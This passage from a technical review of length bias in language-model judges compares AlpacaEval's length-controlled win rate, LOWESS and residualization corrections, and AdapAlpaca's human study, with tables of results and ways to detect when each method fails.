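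### Gameability in other tests

Huang and colleagues report gameability of 11.05% and 27.9% for AlpacaEval's two win rates, close to the 10% and 26% in the table above. Their figure caption lists the higher number for the LC win rate. This is probably a mistake, since it would mean that length control made the score easier to manipulate.

They also tested a simpler relative of their LOWESS correction. Instead of fitting a weighted line around each answer's length, it subtracts the average reward of all answers within a fixed distance of that length. On AlpacaEval's answers, gameability across eight reward models was:

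| Correction | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval's LC regression | 9.5% | 18.3% |
| Plain local average | 8.8% | 12.2% |
| LOWESS | 9.0% | 11.8% |

The plain average does almost as well as LOWESS and has lower gameability than the LC regression for every reward model. The smoothing details therefore seem to matter less than fitting one curve to all models' answers, which both local methods do.

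Gameability seems to be a reasonable measure of a reward model's length bias. Huang and colleagues compared it with accuracy on a separate set of 17 test cases designed to expose a preference for length. Across ten reward models, the rank correlation was −0.88, so models that were easier to game tended to make more mistakes on these cases.

Testing three prompts may still understate how far a developer can move a score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* varied answer length in small steps, using a version of Llama 3 8B trained to obey word limits. The model's LC win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the limit. At the best setting it scored about as well as Mistral Medium, a stronger model on the leaderboard. The tightest limits were a tenth of the original ones and probably forced the model to leave out useful content, so not all of the six-point range is length bias.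 Even so, a developer who is free to set the length could pick whichever one scores highest.

### AdapAlpaca's human study

Hu and colleagues conclude from a human study that the LC win rate is badly misaligned with human preferences. They divided the 805 instructions into eight parts and randomly assigned five of the 25 raters to each. The raters compared each answer with AlpacaEval's original reference and with an AdapAlpaca reference from the same length interval as the answer.

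The study tests each of three models with a concise prompt, a detailed prompt and a "quality enhancement" prompt, which asks for a richly detailed answer that is also relevant and logical. The quality enhancement prompt raised GPT-4's raw win rate from 50% to 70.16%.

The LC win rate estimates the result at equal length, so it is fairer to compare it with the human win rate against references of similar length. Hu and colleagues compare it with the human win rate against the original references, where people saw the answers at their actual lengths. The last two columns of the table give the LC win rate minus each human win rate, in percentage points.

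| Answers | LC win rate | Humans, original references | Humans, matched references | LC minus original | LC minus matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concise | 35.16% | 10.81% | 29.56% | +24.4 | +5.6 |
| GPT-4, detailed | 54.13% | 61.61% | 56.02% | −7.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-4, quality enhancement | 49.37% | 66.70% | 58.88% | −17.3 | −9.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 25.73% | 5.67% | 7.24% | +20.1 | +18.5 |
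| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 38.62% | 46.12% | 41.99% | −7.5 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, quality enhancement | 42.59% | 53.48% | 51.63% | −10.9 | −9.0 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 31.03% | 9.24% | 8.56% | +21.8 | +22.5 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 38.50% | 45.52% | 39.97% | −7.0 | −1.5 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, quality enhancement | 40.62% | 46.61% | 43.18% | −6.0 | −2.6 |

For GPT-4, most of the apparent error comes from the choice of comparison. The average absolute gap falls from 16.4 points to 5.7 when the references match in length. Across all nine rows, it falls from 13.6 points to 8.3, which is still large.

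The concise answers from Llama and Qwen account for much of the remaining difference between the LC and human win rates. People rated these answers only slightly better, or slightly worse, against shorter references, yet the LC win rate is about 20 points higher than the human one. The regression may be extrapolating badly from answers much shorter than the original references. The matched references may also contribute to the difference, because even the shortest ones can be much longer than a very brief answer.

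The regression behind the LC win rate may have over-corrected the quality enhancement results, removing a real improvement along with the length bias. People preferred GPT-4's answers 58.88% of the time against references of similar length, but the LC win rate puts those answers slightly below 50%. However, if many of the enhanced answers ran to 800 words or more, they were compared with AdapAlpaca's longest references, which were apparently weaker, and so easier to beat, than the originals would have been at equal length.

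These doubts also apply to the study's main result in favour of AdapAlpaca. Against matched references, the GPT-4 judge's win rates were within 1.2 points of the human ones in all nine cases. (The paper misprints two of these differences for GPT-4's answers. Calculated from its own win rates, they are −0.66 and −1.07.) This agreement is very close, since chance alone would give the difference a standard deviation of about 1.9 points if the judge and the raters disagreed on 30% of pairs, equally often in each direction. But the judge and the raters saw the same references, so their agreement can't show whether those references were equally good at every length.

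### Subtracting length or swapping the order

Xu and colleagues compared their correction with two simpler methods on their pools of answers with known quality. Their correction models quality, length bias and position bias jointly. Length residualization ranks the answers without any correction, then fits a line that predicts each answer's estimated quality from its length, and keeps only the difference from that line. Order-swapping with a majority vote, a common remedy for position bias, shows the judge each pair in both orders.

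| Method | Share of the five best answers found |
|---|---|
| No correction | 61% |
| Order-swapping with majority vote | 61% |
| Length residualization | 85% |
| Joint model | 85% |

These are averages over the five judges that were competent but clearly biased. It isn't surprising that residualization and the joint model tied, because both assume that quality is unrelated to length. At the usual settings, they subtract almost the same amount.

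Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct for length bias because it doesn't change their lengths. The uncorrected ranking already used both orders of every pair, so most of the position bias had cancelled out before the majority vote.

The joint model also estimates position bias and gives a measure of uncertainty that can guide the choice of further comparisons. An evaluator who already has a full set of verdicts and only wants a ranking can use the simpler method.

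How much either correction helps depends on how many answers the evaluator needs to select. For these judges, the uncorrected ranking found the single best answer 97% of the time, and the joint model found it every time. For the best ten out of 30, correction raised the share found from 82% to 87%. The improvement was greatest for the best five. Exactly five answers in each pool contain no false statements, so this is the cut-off at which elaborate answers of slightly lower quality can most easily displace terse ones.

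### When few answers have the right length

*reWordBench* (2025) shows how much data strict length matching can discard. The paper proposes a way to make reward models less sensitive to changes in wording, then checks whether the new reward model leads to better answers than an ordinary one. To rule out length as the explanation, it keeps only non-identical pairs of answers whose lengths differ by at most three tokens, which leaves between 100 and 250 pairs in each setting.

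With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the new reward model's answers won 58% and 57% of the matched pairs in two settings where the model chose the best of several answers. They won 52% in a third setting, where the model selected answers for further training. These win rates have standard errors of 3 to 5 points, so 58% and 57% are moderate evidence of an improvement that doesn't depend on length, and 52% is hardly any evidence.

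*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) reports an LC win rate that may have been distorted by a lack of suitable answers. Training Llama 3 8B on a stronger model's answers made its own answers 1,883 characters longer on average. The trained model's LC win rate looked too high given its score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known correct answers. It scored 43.9% on that benchmark, only slightly above the original model's 41.45%, while other training methods reached up to 49.1%.

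The suspected cause is that the model almost never wrote answers as short as the references. The mismatch alone doesn't prove that the LC win rate was wrong, because MixEval-Hard measures different abilities. The paper suggests prompting such a model for shorter answers and adding the results to the data. The regression would then have comparisons between answers of nearly equal length, although an answer prompted to be brief may differ in more than length.

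### Checking an adjusted score

With human labels, an evaluator can check for residual length bias directly. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of judges that evaluate answers about images, divides the pairs by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter answer. Its measure of length bias is

$$\text{LB}=\text{accuracy when the longer answer is better}-\text{accuracy when the shorter answer is better}$$

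The value is positive if the judge favours longer answers and negative if it favours shorter ones. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the ordinary Qwen reward model had an LB of 23.8 points, which FiMi-RM reduced to 7.9. A small difference isn't proof of bias, because the pairs in one group may be harder. And if the human labellers favoured length for its own sake, a judge that copies their labels perfectly has an LB of zero.

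Over-correction needs a different check, such as the regression from *Play Favorites*, which shows whether length still predicts the judge's scores once human scores are included. If it doesn't, the judge favours length no more than people do, and removing the whole length effect would make the judge agree with them less. If the concern is people's own preference for length, comparing two versions of the same content is more informative.

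The table compares the methods' assumptions and what each method leaves uncorrected. The checks in the last column don't detect over-correction, which can affect every method except the raw win rate.

| Method | What it assumes | Residual length bias | Data lost | How to detect failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | Length doesn't affect the judge, or its effect is wanted | All of it | None | Prompt for concise and verbose answers and see whether the score moves |
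| LC regression | The chosen curve fits the judge, and a model's longer answers aren't better or worse | Little if the curve fits; more than half of the prompt effect for four of six models tested | None, but the estimate is a guess if no answers are near the reference length | Compare predictions with actual win rates in length bins; count answers near equal length |
| Length-normalized | One divisor suits every model with the same average length difference | Gameability of 15% on AlpacaEval | None | Swap the two models and see whether the scores add up to 100% |
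| Length-balanced | Longer and shorter answers differ from the references by similar amounts | About a third in typical cases | None, but a small group can dominate the score | Check the size and average length difference of both groups |
| Several length bins | Length matters little within a bin, and its effects on either side of zero cancel | About 10% with five equal bins, in favourable conditions | Any bins that are empty | Change the number of bins |
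| Matching within a tolerance | The instructions that remain are typical of the rest | Small | Often most comparisons | Compare the kinds of instructions kept and discarded |
| Matching, then regression | As for matching, and the curve is roughly right near equal length | Very small | Less than with matching alone, if the tolerance is wider | Change the tolerance |
| References of matching length | References are equally good at every length | Some, because the intervals are wide | Answers outside the intervals | Have people compare the references with each other |
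| Subtracting a length curve or residualizing | Average quality is the same at every length | Almost no overall correlation, but biases on different prompts can cancel out | None | Measure the correlation separately for each kind of prompt |
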